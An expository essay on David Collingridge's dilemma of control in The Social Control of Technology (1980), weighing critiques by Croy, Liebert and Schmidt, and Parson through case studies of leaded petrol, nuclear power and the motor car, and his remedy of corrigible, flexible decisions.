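# David Collingridge's Dilemma of Control in The Social Control of Technology (1980)

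## What the book argues: the dilemma of control

The dilemma of control is a problem in technology policy that the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects on society to say what should change. By the time they know, other things depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive and takes years. Later writers usually call this problem the Collingridge dilemma.

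### Collingridge and technology assessment

Collingridge (1945–2005) worked in the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University in Birmingham. The physicist Ernest Braun had founded the unit in 1973 to study the social side of technology, including what governments could do about it. Wellcome Collection's catalogue entry *David Collingridge* lists *Technology and Survival* (1977), which he wrote with Braun, and *Science Speaks to Power* (1986), a book on expert advice that he wrote with Colin Reeve. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he was active in research from the late 1970s to the early 1990s and wanted people whom technology policy usually leaves out to have some influence over which technologies get built and in what form.

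One of the unit's subjects was technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely social effects. The practice began in the United States in the 1960s, with studies of subjects such as supersonic air travel and pollution. Assessors hoped to work out the consequences of a technology early, so that policymakers could prepare for them or avoid the bad ones. Collingridge thought that nobody could make the forecasts this required.

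Collingridge drew his reasons partly from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can never prove a theory true and that they make progress by finding their mistakes. Collingridge extended this view, fallibilism, which treats error as unavoidable, from theories to decisions. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that he denied that anyone can ever justify a decision. He opposed what he called the "justificationist school" in philosophy, political science and the study of decision-making. Under Bayesian decision theory, one of his targets, the decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a probability and a value, and picks the option with the highest expected gain. Collingridge replied that nobody can list all the outcomes early in a technology's life, so the choice is a decision under ignorance.

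### The argument and its wording

The book opens by asking whether people can control their technology: "can we get it to do what we want" (quoted in *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology*, 2019), and can we avoid the consequences we do not want? Collingridge argues that to avoid a harm, somebody must know that the technology does or will do harm, and it must still be possible to change the technology to prevent the harm. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time.

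Collingridge states the dilemma briefly on page 11, in a passage that Nordmann (2010) reproduces in *A forensics of wishing*: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but once people see the need, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". On page 19 he explains more fully that controlling a technology is "difficult, and not rarely impossible", because early on "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to warrant the effort, and later "control has become costly and slow".

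The long version of the dilemma, on page 19, is more careful than the short, more quotable one on page 11. In the short version, Collingridge claims that nobody can foresee the need for change at all. In the long version, he allows that people may well suspect a harm but lack enough knowledge to justify acting on the suspicion. He is similarly guarded on page 17, where he writes that the future of a technology "cannot be foreseen in any detail", a sentence that Liebert and Schmidt (2010) highlight in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*. A single early warning that came true therefore refutes only the short version.

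*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates the dilemma as a conflict between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. The conflict depends on the normal order of events in a technology's life. Let K be the time at which people first know enough about a harm to justify acting on it, and C the last time at which they can still act without unacceptable expense or disruption. If K comes before C, control works in the period between them, but Collingridge claims that C usually comes first.

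Croy reports that Collingridge called the two halves of the dilemma the "prediction horn" and the "control horn" (in logic, a horn is one of a dilemma's unwelcome alternatives). Many summaries now use the terms "information problem" and "power problem". These look like later labels, since they appear in none of the passages from the book that Croy and Nordmann quote. The wording also still varies. Krafft's German thesis, *Vorstellung eines sozioinformatischen Analyseansatzes zur Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021), pairs the information problem with an "implementation problem".

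### The motor car and the Green Revolution

Collingridge's best-known illustration is the motor car. In Croy's retelling, people in 1908 could easily have changed the car's design and use, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources or the changes in social life. By the time Collingridge wrote, these effects were obvious, but the car's design and use had become hard to change.

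British parliamentary records of that year support the point about prediction. In a House of Lords debate on 29 July, Lord Willoughby complained above all about dust (Hansard, 1908). He said cars covered roadside cottages with it in summer and with mud in winter, and a market gardener at Brentford had told the Royal Commission on Motor Cars that it ruined his produce. Willoughby also cited newspaper reports of 932 motor accidents in 1907, in which 215 people were killed, and regretted the effect on horse-breeding. The Royal Commission's main recommendations two years earlier, according to The Spectator (1906), were to replace the general limit of twenty miles an hour with one of twelve in towns, villages and dangerous places, and to spend the taxes on motor cars on better roads. Willoughby did not complain about exhaust fumes. Refiners began adding lead to petrol only in the 1920s, so a forecaster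 in 1908 would have had to foresee the additive before foreseeing its effects.

The debates fit less well with the claim that change was easy. Drastic redesign was still thinkable. Hansard (1908) records that on 20 July Harold Cox asked in the Commons whether the government would consider banning any vehicle able to exceed fifteen miles an hour on the level. But Lord Montagu, who spoke for the motorists, warned the Lords that drastic laws would hit a large number of workers and a large amount of capital, and Willoughby admitted that the police could not enforce the existing speed limit on open roads. Britain then had about 60,000 cars, by Montagu's rough estimate. Change was surely easier than it would have been in 1980, which is all Collingridge's argument requires. But neither horn of the dilemma explains why the government, which knew about the dust and had a commission's proposals for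 dealing with it, was waiting for motorists and the public to agree.

Collingridge's other example is the Green Revolution, the campaign that from the 1960s brought modern machinery, fertilisers and high-yield crop varieties to farmers in poor countries. Krafft explains that its promoters wanted to reduce hunger and so prevent violent revolutions, and that the serious harms appeared only when the programme was far advanced. For these harms, Krafft cites a 2009 article in *The Nation*, which lists displaced farmers, slums around the cities, heavier use of pesticides and falling water tables. The article appeared about three decades after Collingridge's book, so we cannot tell from it which of these effects he had in mind. Unlike the car, the Green Revolution had a stated social purpose from the start, but this did not help its planners foresee the harms. Collingridge saw in such cases a "huge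 disparity between our technical competence and our understanding" of what technology does to society, and he blamed it for the widespread hostility to technology in his day.

### Two reconstructions and a way between the horns

Collingridge calls his problem a dilemma but never lays it out as a formal argument. Croy does so for him, twice. One version concerns the stage that a technology has reached:

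1. A technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when change is costly, hard and slow.
2. At the early stage, control is impossible.
3. At the late stage, control is not feasible.
4. Therefore control is either impossible or not feasible.

The other concerns what people try to do:

1. People who want to control a technology either predict its consequences early or react to the consequences as they appear.
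2. Prediction fails, because early forecasts are unreliable.
3. Reaction fails, because the technology has become rigid.
4. Therefore the attempt fails, for one reason or the other.

Both are what logicians call constructive dilemmas: A or B; if A then C; if B then D; therefore C or D. The form is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise.

In the version about stages, the second premise seems to conflict with page 19, which describes the early stage as the time when people can control the technology. The premise holds only if "control" means changing the technology so as to avoid the harm, which people who do not know about the harm could do only by luck. The conclusion is also stronger than Collingridge's own wording, which allows that control sometimes succeeds, though with difficulty and expense.

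The version about strategies is more useful because it shows which premise each possible reply attacks. Technology assessors and Bayesian decision theorists attack the second premise by trying to forecast better. Collingridge thought this was hopeless and attacked the third. Technologies become rigid through entrenchment, as other technologies and institutions adjust to them, but he believed that people could choose courses of action that stay easy to correct, a property he called corrigibility. He therefore thought the dilemma could be solved, though a reader who knows only the sentence on page 11 might think otherwise. Nordmann also points out that Collingridge looked to a continuing kind of control to keep the problem from arising, and never expected knowledge of the future to solve it.

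In his own reply, Croy rejects the first premise of the version about stages. He argues that many technologies, perhaps most, fit neither of its two alternatives. Their developers can make reliable predictions to some degree, and how far those predictions reach is an empirical question. For example, forecasters in 1990 could not foresee everything about the electric car, but they could predict far more about it than forecasters in 1908 could about the car. Croy also complains that Collingridge gives no guidance on when a technology counts as new.

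This is a good objection to the bare claim that early prediction is impossible, and it exposes a gap in what Collingridge took from Popper. Any forecast may turn out wrong, but it does not follow that all forecasts are equally useless. Collingridge needs evidence from cases to show that. The electric car helps Croy less than it seems to, because forecasters in 1990 had already learned from eighty years of petrol cars, at great expense, what happens when millions of people drive. Experience with an old technology makes K come earlier for closely related ones. Collingridge could accept this, since he wanted people to learn from earlier decisions of a similar class, as Genus and Stirling point out. The middle ground is much narrower for a technology without close relatives, and even there a partial forecast is useful only if it is good enough, before C, to justify acting.

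### Three assumptions about time, knowledge and actors

Liebert and Schmidt instead examine the dilemma's underlying assumptions about time, knowledge and who acts. They argue that changes in the way research works have cast doubt on all of these assumptions.

They observe that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, and they trace his account to a linear model of innovation, which runs from science to the market without feedback. The vagueness is a weakness, because nobody can test the claim on a particular technology without some way of dating K and C. The linear model seems less essential to the dilemma, since change could become expensive before people know a technology's effects even in a process full of feedback. Nordmann objects more radically that people can act only in the present, and that searching for the right moment to shape the future treats this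 ordinary human limit as an obstacle to be removed. On that reading the dilemma is close to trivial. But Collingridge makes a narrower claim, that a technology gets harder to change as people come to rely on it. This is a fact about technologies that might have been otherwise, and it probably varies a good deal from one to the next.

The assumption about knowledge is that only factual, quantitative knowledge counts, above all knowledge of consequences. Liebert and Schmidt reply that much research today is "technoscience", in which basic and applied work are no longer clearly separate and practical purposes guide even fundamental research. People can therefore debate what a line of research is for, and what it might make possible, before it has had any consequences. This lets an assessor do more early on, but it would help most with harms that follow from a technology's purpose and much less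 with unintended harms such as smog. Liebert and Schmidt add that Collingridge argues against too narrow a view of knowledge later in the book.

Liebert and Schmidt find that the dilemma presupposes a controller who stands outside the process, like an engineer at a machine tool, and observes it, predicts its behaviour and adjusts it. This controller is usually a politician. In the sentence on page 11, Collingridge does not name anyone who does the foreseeing or the changing. Liebert and Schmidt would include researchers and other participants, who can influence a technology from within as it takes shape. Their criticism applies more to the way Collingridge states the problem than to his wider views. His later chapters reject both rule by experts and the idea that politicians should simply decide, and his sympathy for people without a voice in technology policy is hard to reconcile with a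 single controller.

Liebert and Schmidt warn that the dilemma, taken by itself, may encourage pessimism about control and so support technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever society wants. Collingridge did not draw this conclusion. Liebert and Schmidt read him as holding that people could eliminate the dilemma if they kept their technologies controllable. They find this too demanding, because anyone who took his criteria seriously might develop no new technologies at all. They aim instead to cope with the dilemma, which they do not expect to eliminate.

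## Why established technologies are hard to change

The control horn of the dilemma depends on the claim that a technology gets harder to change as it gets older. Collingridge gave several reasons for this, which may apply to a given technology to very different degrees. Genus and Stirling list entrenchment, the hedging circle, competition, dogmatism among experts, and large scale, which usually brings long lead times. Nuclear power and lead in petrol make good test cases because they differ so much, one being a vast industrial system and the other a cheap additive.

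### Entrenchment: lead in petrol

Entrenchment, the subject of the book's third chapter, can begin when a firm adopts a component to solve a problem. Suppliers then build plants to make it, designers of related products start to rely on it, and officials write rules based on its use. Even if nobody intends to protect the component, anyone who later wants to remove it must also change everything built around it. Genus and Stirling compare this with "lock-in", the economist Brian Arthur's later term for the advantage a technology gains because many people already use it.

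*Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes a case that follows these steps closely. In the early 1920s General Motors had a powerful new engine that "knocked" because the petrol ignited too soon. The company's chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that tetraethyl lead cured the knock, but the company could still have chosen alcohol. In October 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting on petrol blended with 30 per cent alcohol and told his colleagues that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages", although it was expensive.

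The first adjustment was to the fuel itself. Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* explains that burning lead leaves a solid oxide that jams the engine, so Midgley added ethylene dibromide to carry the lead out with the exhaust. The next adjustments were institutional. In 1924 General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the lead additive, and by the mid-1930s at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained it. Ethyl would not let dealers who sold alcohol blends handle its product wholesale, and in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol as unsafe. By the time Ethyl lost an antitrust case over its sales practices in the Supreme Court in 1940, a rival alcohol blend once sold at 2,000 filling stations had already failed.

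Engines also changed in ways that favoured lead. According to a magazine article from the Cato Institute, leaded petrol was as important as any innovation in the horsepower race that ran from the end of the Second World War through the 1960s. More powerful engines compressed the fuel harder and needed petrol that resisted knocking, so refiners had another reason to keep adding lead. People also forgot the alternatives. Needleman and Gee report that when Thomas Reed of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began to study alcohol fuel in 1974, he knew of no earlier work on it. A reformer who had only an additive to replace in 1925 would have had to deal with refineries, filling stations and millions of engines by 1970.

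### Competition

Competition between firms or countries narrows the range of options that people consider. Genus and Stirling explain that rivals try to get ahead with the same technology and stop exploring others or questioning their shared direction.

General Motors turned to lead while trying to catch up with Ford. A 1925 letter from Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, shows the same competitive pressure between nations. Hayhurst privately agreed with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but feared that progress could not continue under such restrictions "if we are to survive among the nations". A week later, he publicly declared leaded petrol safe.

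Competition can also help change an established technology. When Germany tightened its rules on lead and exhaust fumes in the 1980s, manufacturers that had already fitted catalytic converters for the American market gained an advantage, according to a German study that Needleman and Gee include. Competition seems to protect an established technology only while the main rivals all profit from it, so it is a less dependable obstacle to change than entrenchment.

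### The hedging circle

In his fifth chapter, Collingridge describes a loop in energy planning that he calls the hedging circle. Planners forecast how much energy people will want as the economy grows. They forecast generously because building too little would cause blackouts, and the expense of some idle power stations seems modest by comparison. Consumers then adjust to the plentiful supply, for instance by installing electric heating, and demand rises to meet it. The forecast appears to have been right, so the planners use the same method next time.

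An invented example shows why over-building looks cheaper than under-building. Demand today is 100 units, and planners think that in ten years it could be anywhere from 110 to 150, with every figure equally likely. They judge that a unit of shortage costs nine times as much as a unit of idle capacity. They should therefore build until the chance of a shortage falls to one in ten, which happens at 146 units, 16 more than the average forecast of 130. If consumption then grows to 146, the next forecast starts from that figure, and nobody notices that the extra 16 units were built as insurance against a shortage.

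According to Genus and Stirling, planners count an error only as a failure to meet the demand they forecast, and the existing system offers them little variety. More large, central power stations then look safer than local generation or energy saving, because any shortfall from these alternatives would count as a failure. The planners' arithmetic is correct, but they leave out the cost of tying the country to one kind of plant for decades.

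If demand rises because planners have built more power stations, the rise does not show that they forecast well. Testing their forecasts would require comparing them with planners who built less in similar conditions. But if prices rise or the economy slows, the extra demand may never appear, leaving stations idle and showing that the forecast was too high.

### Lead time and scale: nuclear power

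A nuclear power station takes a long time to build, comes in very large units, needs most of its funding before it produces any electricity, and depends on special facilities such as uranium enrichment plants. Genus and Stirling list these as Collingridge's signs of a large and inflexible technology.

When a technology has a long lead time, people make more commitments before they can learn from a mistake. If a country orders one power station a year and each takes ten years to build, it will have about ten under way before the first has generated any electricity or revealed any faults. Britain did something similar between 1965 and 1970, when it ordered five stations with a new type of gas-cooled reactor and had only a small prototype to learn from. The first of the five to generate electricity did so in 1976. Dungeness B, which was ordered first, did not start generating until 1983, three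 years after Collingridge's book came out.

Heavy capital spending makes a mistake harder to correct once it is discovered. After a utility has paid for a reactor, it saves little by closing it, since fuel is a small part of the cost. A station that nobody would choose to build again may therefore still be worth running. Closing it would also reduce the need for enrichment plants and specialised staff. Collingridge accepted that large units could be cheaper to run, but he thought planners counted those savings and ignored the losses that large scale would bring if the decision turned out to be wrong.

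Collingridge took the case much further in later books. *Technology in the Policy Process* (1983) examines the nuclear programmes of Britain, the United States and France, and finds the breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, to be even less flexible. *The Management of Scale* (1992) adds system-built high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. These studies support the general argument he made in 1980 but were not part of his evidence for it at the time.

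Leaded petrol had hardly any of these features. From 1926 the recommended limit in the United States was three cubic centimetres of additive per gallon, and a refiner could change the dose far more quickly than a utility could replace a reactor. Yet lead stayed in petrol for seventy years. Large scale can make a technology hard to change, but a small, cheap component can become just as hard to remove if enough other things depend on it.

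### Dogmatism and the Kehoe problem

The last obstacle is expert bias. In his ninth chapter, Collingridge argues that people with an interest in an established technology can protect it from criticism, especially when nobody independent examines their claims. Genus and Stirling report three arrangements that he blamed for hiding this bias: some interests can afford far more expertise than others, a few experts may dominate a field, and officials may keep key facts secret. The danger from a few dominant experts is the "Kehoe problem", named after Robert Kehoe, the American toxicologist whose findings set the accepted safe level of exposure to lead.

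Kehoe owed his position to a scandal. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of tetraethyl lead poisoning, and another 35 had severe symptoms. The Surgeon General called a conference for the following May, where the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed. An official committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage staff and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might still prove harmful and urged the government to continue the research. The government did not do so, and for the next forty years, Needleman and Gee write, Ethyl and General Motors paid for and carried out all studies of the additive. Together with DuPont they gave $130,000 to start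 a laboratory in Cincinnati, and Kehoe became its director.

Kehoe compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with other men in the same factory. He found lead in both groups and concluded that its presence was natural and could not be very harmful. When critics objected that everyone in the factory was breathing the fumes, he went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City, found lead there as well, and took this as confirmation. But comparing two exposed groups can show only the effect of the difference in their exposure, not the harm that both suffer. A British committee that took advice from Kehoe still reported in 1930 that leaded petrol would not endanger even policemen on traffic duty.

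The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist from outside the field who had worked out the age of the Earth. He measured lead in ancient mummies, deep-sea fish and the Greenland ice, and he and his colleagues estimated that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. In a 1965 paper he argued that the levels Kehoe called "normal" were merely typical. The journal had asked Kehoe to review the paper, and he recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. In the 1960s, American health authorities worried about a child only if the child's blood contained at least 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre. By the early 1990s they had cut that threshold to 10.

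Herbert Needleman took part in this dispute. In 1979 he published a study of more than 2,000 children that linked lead in their milk teeth to lower intelligence scores, and the industry attacked him for it. He is therefore hard on Kehoe in his history, but the flaw in Kehoe's comparison is clear without it.

The case complicates Collingridge's account of how people learn about a technology's effects. Experts foresaw the harm in 1925, but officials thought the evidence too weak to justify a ban, much as the long version of the dilemma predicts. Yet forty years of use did little to strengthen that evidence, because the companies that sold the additive also controlled the research. The two horns of the dilemma are therefore connected, since the interests that form around a technology can both make it harder to change and delay the knowledge that would justify changing it.

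### Parson's review of the record

Collingridge drew his evidence mainly from the 1960s and 1970s. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, examines the decades since and finds that the United States and other industrial democracies have controlled such risks much better than the starkest form of the dilemma implies. He explains the successes in terms of how much people knew about each risk and how much power they had to control it.

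Some new technologies cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine or factory may have a novel design, but it still burns known fuels and emits known pollutants, so regulators can understand the danger without fully understanding the invention. Parson puts most of the environmental successes in this group. Regulators usually act late, for example after millions of polluting cars are on the road, but they tend to catch up unless sudden or irreversible environmental damage happens first.

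Strong control can make up for limited knowledge. Airlines and nuclear power stations can fail in ways too complicated to predict, but relatively few competent organisations run them, hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle, and engineers can add many layers of protection. Parson also counts the control of some extreme risks from scientific research, including early genetic engineering and particle colliders, as a tentative success, though he admits that the world may simply have been lucky. Governments could control this research through funding, and scientists halted some of the genetic work while they assessed it.

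Control has been less successful where scientists discovered a previously unknown harm from an established product, such as smog from car exhausts or ozone damage from chlorofluorocarbons. It has also been difficult where the danger depends mostly on how people use a technology, as with smartphones, and where one name covers many different activities, as with nanotechnology or artificial intelligence.

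Leaded petrol doesn't fit this scheme easily. Lead was a familiar poison and refiners knew how much they were adding, so it ought to have been easy to control. Parson could reply that harm from very low doses was a newly discovered mechanism, and he does allow for substances that prove harmful at lower levels than previously known. But Henderson described slow, cumulative poisoning in 1925, and Kehoe's followers still denied it in 1965. Experts may be arguing over whether a danger counts as familiar in the first place.

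Parson's boldest example is nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest instance of the dilemma. Parson calls its safety record a remarkable success. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. The projected number of radiation deaths among the public around Fukushima in Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami wrecked reactors in 2011, also rounds to zero, though he attributes about fifty deaths among ill and elderly people to the evacuation. The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterward, and he cites a projection of 4,000 later cancer deaths. He compares these figures with deaths caused by pollution from American coal-fired power stations, estimated at 23,600 in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010.

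Parson adds a thought experiment in which the United States replaces its coal plants with Chernobyl-style reactors, suffers up to three such disasters a year, and still saves thousands of lives. This holds only with the 2004 figure for coal deaths. Three Chernobyls would kill about 12,100 people, so with the 2010 figure the number of lives saved falls to about 1,100. The result also depends on the projection of 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl. An earlier United Nations estimate, which Parson mentions in a note, was 10,000, and at that rate two disasters a year would kill more people than coal did in 2010. His broader point still holds, since no country has come near such a rate of accidents. He cautions that a few decades may be too short a time to judge rare catastrophes, and that nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons remain unsolved problems.

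This answers anyone who thinks that people cannot make a dangerous technology safer once it is in wide use. But Collingridge also objected that nuclear power was expensive and inflexible, and a low death toll does not answer that objection. It may even support him, because Parson explains that the industry achieved safety by building precaution into its equipment and routines, possibly too much of it, and at excessive cost. Extra safety systems add to the capital that a utility must commit before it learns whether the decision was a good one. Coal is also a convenient comparison. Planners caught in the hedging circle were neglecting local generation and energy saving, and Collingridge would care about nuclear power's record against those alternatives instead.

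*Entrapment in large technology systems* (2000), a study of institutional commitment in the nuclear industry published twenty years after Collingridge's book, still urged governments to pay much more attention to keeping infrastructure reversible and adaptable. A country can apparently control the dangers of its reactors quite well and still find it very hard to reverse its decision to have them.

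### How leaded petrol ended

When *The Social Control of Technology* appeared in 1980, Americans were already phasing out leaded petrol, one of the most entrenched technologies of the century. General Motors, which had introduced it, sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 the company announced that it would fit catalytic converters to new cars to meet the Clean Air Act. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so General Motors now needed to get rid of leaded petrol. The fuel became less entrenched because carmakers were adopting a new technology that could not work with it.

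Ethyl and DuPont went to court to fight the government's limits on lead and lost on appeal in 1976. Over the next four years refiners halved the amount of lead they used, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. The phase-out was complete in 1995, seventy years after Henderson's warning.

Countries reduced the lead in petrol slowly, but some were slower than others. Germany and Britain both decided in 1971 to reduce it. Germany reached a limit of 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976. Britain planned to reach 0.4 by 1976, postponed it, and did not decide on 0.15 until 1981. Drivers in the two countries used much the same technology, so entrenchment in engines can hardly explain the gap. In his account of European policy in Needleman and Gee's history, Nigel Haigh suggests that Britain may have moved slowly because it had Europe's largest factory making the lead additive.

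"Costly" is a less accurate description of the removal of lead from petrol. In 1973 the American industry advertised that it would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the government estimated 30,000. The cost to the German economy as a whole seems to have been insignificant. Many engines needed little or no change. Motor Sport's *Matters of moment, December 1989* (1989) reported that by the end of that year hundreds of car models could run on unleaded petrol and others could do so after conversion, while only a few, such as Ferraris and Lamborghinis, still required lead. Delaying the change cost more than making it. By one estimate, lower blood lead is worth $100 billion to $300 billion to the United States for the children born in each year, through higher intelligence alone.

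Business interests and equipment seem to hold a technology in place in different ways. Old engines and refineries take years to replace, but a company can reverse its position as soon as its business changes, as General Motors did. Companies that oppose a change often supply the estimates of what it would cost, so a technology can look more entrenched than it is.

The rest of the world took longer to phase out leaded petrol. Peter Newman describes a "century-long campaign" in his chapter on the fuel in Koretsky and Stegmaier's *Technologies in Decline*. Even a complete ban controls only the technology and doesn't remove the lead that cars have already left in soil and dust, where children still pick it up.

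## Collingridge's remedy: decisions that can be corrected

Since any decision about a new technology may turn out wrong, Collingridge advised people to prefer the decisions they could most easily correct. He wanted them to keep a way to change course on purpose, before they knew whether they would need it. General Motors had helped to get lead out of petrol more or less by accident, when it adopted a catalytic converter that lead would ruin.

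### Decision under ignorance

Collingridge meant this advice to replace the Bayesian method of picking the option with the highest expected value. If p(s) is the probability of outcome s, and v(a, s) is the value of choosing option a when s occurs, the expected value of a is the sum of p(s) × v(a, s) over all possible outcomes. The method works well for ordinary doubt, because someone who thinks an accident has one chance in a thousand can enter its probability as 0.001.

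Weighing outcomes by their probability and value works badly when the list of outcomes is incomplete. The probabilities must add up to one, so a harm that nobody has thought of gets a probability of zero, although nobody has judged it impossible. A list for the motor car in 1908 would not have included lead in petrol. Adding a line for "anything else" helps only a little, since the analyst can guess its probability but cannot put a value on outcomes that nobody can describe. Collingridge called a choice made with such an incomplete list a decision under ignorance.

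More careful forecasting may identify more possible effects, but forecasters still cannot tell how many they have missed. Collingridge therefore gave up on the prediction half of the dilemma and worked on the control half. He had laid the basis for this in his Aston thesis, *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making* (1979), where he complained that standard theories need "great quantities of factual input" that people seldom have. He proposed that a decision is rational if people expose it to criticism, whether or not it maximises anything, and he developed measures of how easily they could reverse it. Later writers have started from the same difficulty. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment, because prediction cannot deal with the unknowns.

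Croy points out that Collingridge uses "ignorance" in two senses. In formal decision theory, it means not knowing all the possible future states of the world. When Collingridge writes about real technologies, it means only that people cannot predict the consequences well enough to justify control. The second sense is much weaker and covers many more cases, including leaded petrol in 1925, when Yandell Henderson had described the harm but officials thought the evidence was insufficient. People who are ignorant only in this weaker sense may still have a rough idea of the odds.

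### Corrigibility, control and open options

Collingridge defines a highly corrigible decision as one where, if it is mistaken, people can discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake costs them little, and they can correct it quickly and at little expense (p. 32).

Discovering mistakes requires monitoring, which Collingridge describes as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error". Croy considers this perhaps the most important idea Collingridge developed, and distinguishes it from the usual evaluation of whether a system is effective. Leaded petrol would easily have passed such an evaluation because it cured engine knock.

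Two costs determine how bad a mistake is. The error cost is the loss that a mistaken decision causes before people correct it. The control cost is the cost of applying the remedy. If a new road floods the houses beside it, the flood damage is the error cost and the cost of new drains is the control cost. A cheap remedy that takes years can still leave a large error cost, because the damage continues in the meantime.

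Collingridge gives three rules on page 38 and calls them equivalent: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. People can correct the decision to adopt a system if they can steer the system easily, and they can steer it only if other options remain. Genus and Stirling, however, distinguish the first two rules by scope. They take corrigibility to concern particular errors, and controllability to concern how well society can redirect a whole technology.

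Collingridge also advises people who do not know the control costs in advance to choose options with low fixed costs, so that they lose less if they have to abandon them. He recommends technologies that are insensitive to error, where a mistake and its correction "make little difference to the final pay-off". He argues that many small units are usually better than a few large ones, because people can stop, change or replace them one at a time.

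Collingridge admits on page 38 that high flexibility is generally expensive. Small units, for instance, lose economies of scale. His wording is confusing, because he writes that people usually pay for corrigibility with "high control costs", but by his own definition a decision that is easy to correct should have a low control cost. He seems to be using the term loosely for everything people spend on staying in control, including what they spend before anything has gone wrong.

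### The price of flexibility: a power station

The figures in this example are invented, not Collingridge's. A power company expects to need 1,000 megawatts (MW) of new capacity. It can build one large station, paying 100 a year for ten years, or ten 100 MW units at 120 each, finishing one a year. In year four it may discover that it will need only 400 MW.

| Total cost | All 1,000 MW needed | Demand stops at 400 MW |
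|---|---|---|
| One large station | 1,000 | 880 |
| Small units | 1,200 | 480 |

If the company needs all the capacity, the large station saves 200. If demand stops at 400 MW, the company has spent 400 on a station that has produced nothing. Finishing it would cost another 600, so the company abandons it and buys four small units for 480. The 400 is the error cost and the 480 is the control cost. If the company had chosen small units from the start, it would have paid only the 480, so choosing the large station costs 400 more.

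Let p be the probability of the shortfall. Small units have the lower expected cost when 400p is greater than 200(1 − p), or p is greater than one third. More generally, if flexibility costs an extra S when things go as planned and saves L when they do not, it is worth buying when p is greater than S/(S + L). The calculation leaves out discounting and the electricity that the small units would supply in the early years.

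The result also depends on when the company discovers its mistake. After six years, finishing the large station costs only 400 more, compared with 480 for replacements, so the company completes a station much bigger than it needs, for 1,000 in total. A company building small units has by then spent 720 and has two units too many, so the advantage of small units has fallen from 400 to 280. After nine years, the small units have cost 1,080, and the large station would have been cheaper even though demand fell short. The extra money spent on small units may therefore be wasted if the company doesn't monitor demand.

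### Croy's objection about cost

The company in the example can compare one third with its own estimate of p. Croy's main objection is that Collingridge has ruled out any such estimate. No developer can spend everything on finding and correcting errors, so someone who wants to buy flexibility must decide how much to buy. That decision requires some idea of how likely the mistakes are and how much damage they would do. Knowing only that mistakes will happen is not enough, because they may be rare or trivial.

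For a new technology, even S and L may be unknown. Croy returns to the example of the car in 1908 and argues that if people could not foresee its effect on the air, they could not estimate the cost of monitoring air pollution, and the means to monitor it did not exist. People are therefore least able to estimate the cost of flexibility in the early years, when Collingridge thinks it is most available.

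Decision theorists can analyze flexibility if they have probabilities. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) uses standard decision analysis to define and measure it, and distinguishes the kind that matters when new information will arrive later. The small units in the example have this kind of flexibility, since their advantage comes from what the company learns in year four. Collingridge's preference for flexible choices therefore fits the theory he attacked, but he wanted a reason for the preference that didn't depend on probabilities.

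He offered one in *Critical Decision Making* (1982), in a passage that Croy quotes. Collingridge imagines a controller steering a system through an environment, where the system and the environment affect each other. The controller has to choose between two systems but cannot predict the pay-off from either, so the choice can be based only on what is known about the systems themselves. Collingridge concludes that flexibility "is thus to be judged from the system itself".

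This is partly right. An engineer who knows nothing about future demand still knows that one station takes ten years to build while the other design delivers a unit every year, and can calculate how much the company would lose by stopping at any date. If the two designs cost the same, those facts would be a good reason to choose the small units. They would also answer Croy's claim that under complete ignorance people might as well choose at random, since a reversible choice lets them use whatever they learn later.

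But the company cannot tell from a ranking of the two designs whether the more flexible one is worth another 200. Croy complains that Collingridge never connects flexibility with benefits that exceed costs, and he seems to be right about this.

The gap matters less when flexibility is cheap. If the small units cost 102 each instead of 120, the extra cost falls to 20 and the threshold drops from one third to just under one in twenty. A company could be very unsure about demand and still be confident that the risk is above that threshold.

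Judging from the system alone is also risky, because a technology may be flexible in one respect and rigid in another. Ten small coal-fired units adapt well to a fall in demand, but if the problem is coal smoke, the company has to replace all ten. For this reason, the philosopher Eline de Jong (2025) objects in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* that designers of flexible technology need to foresee the problems it may raise, which brings back the prediction horn of the dilemma. Croy similarly argues that every decision closes some options and opens others, and that the number of options is always practically infinite, so people need more *desirable* options and have to predict which those will be.

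Leaded petrol is a difficult case for Collingridge's remedy. Judged by itself in 1925, it would have looked very flexible, and it became rigid only because of what developed around it. Collingridge understood entrenchment, but to judge how entrenched a system will become, people have to look at its surroundings as well as the system itself.

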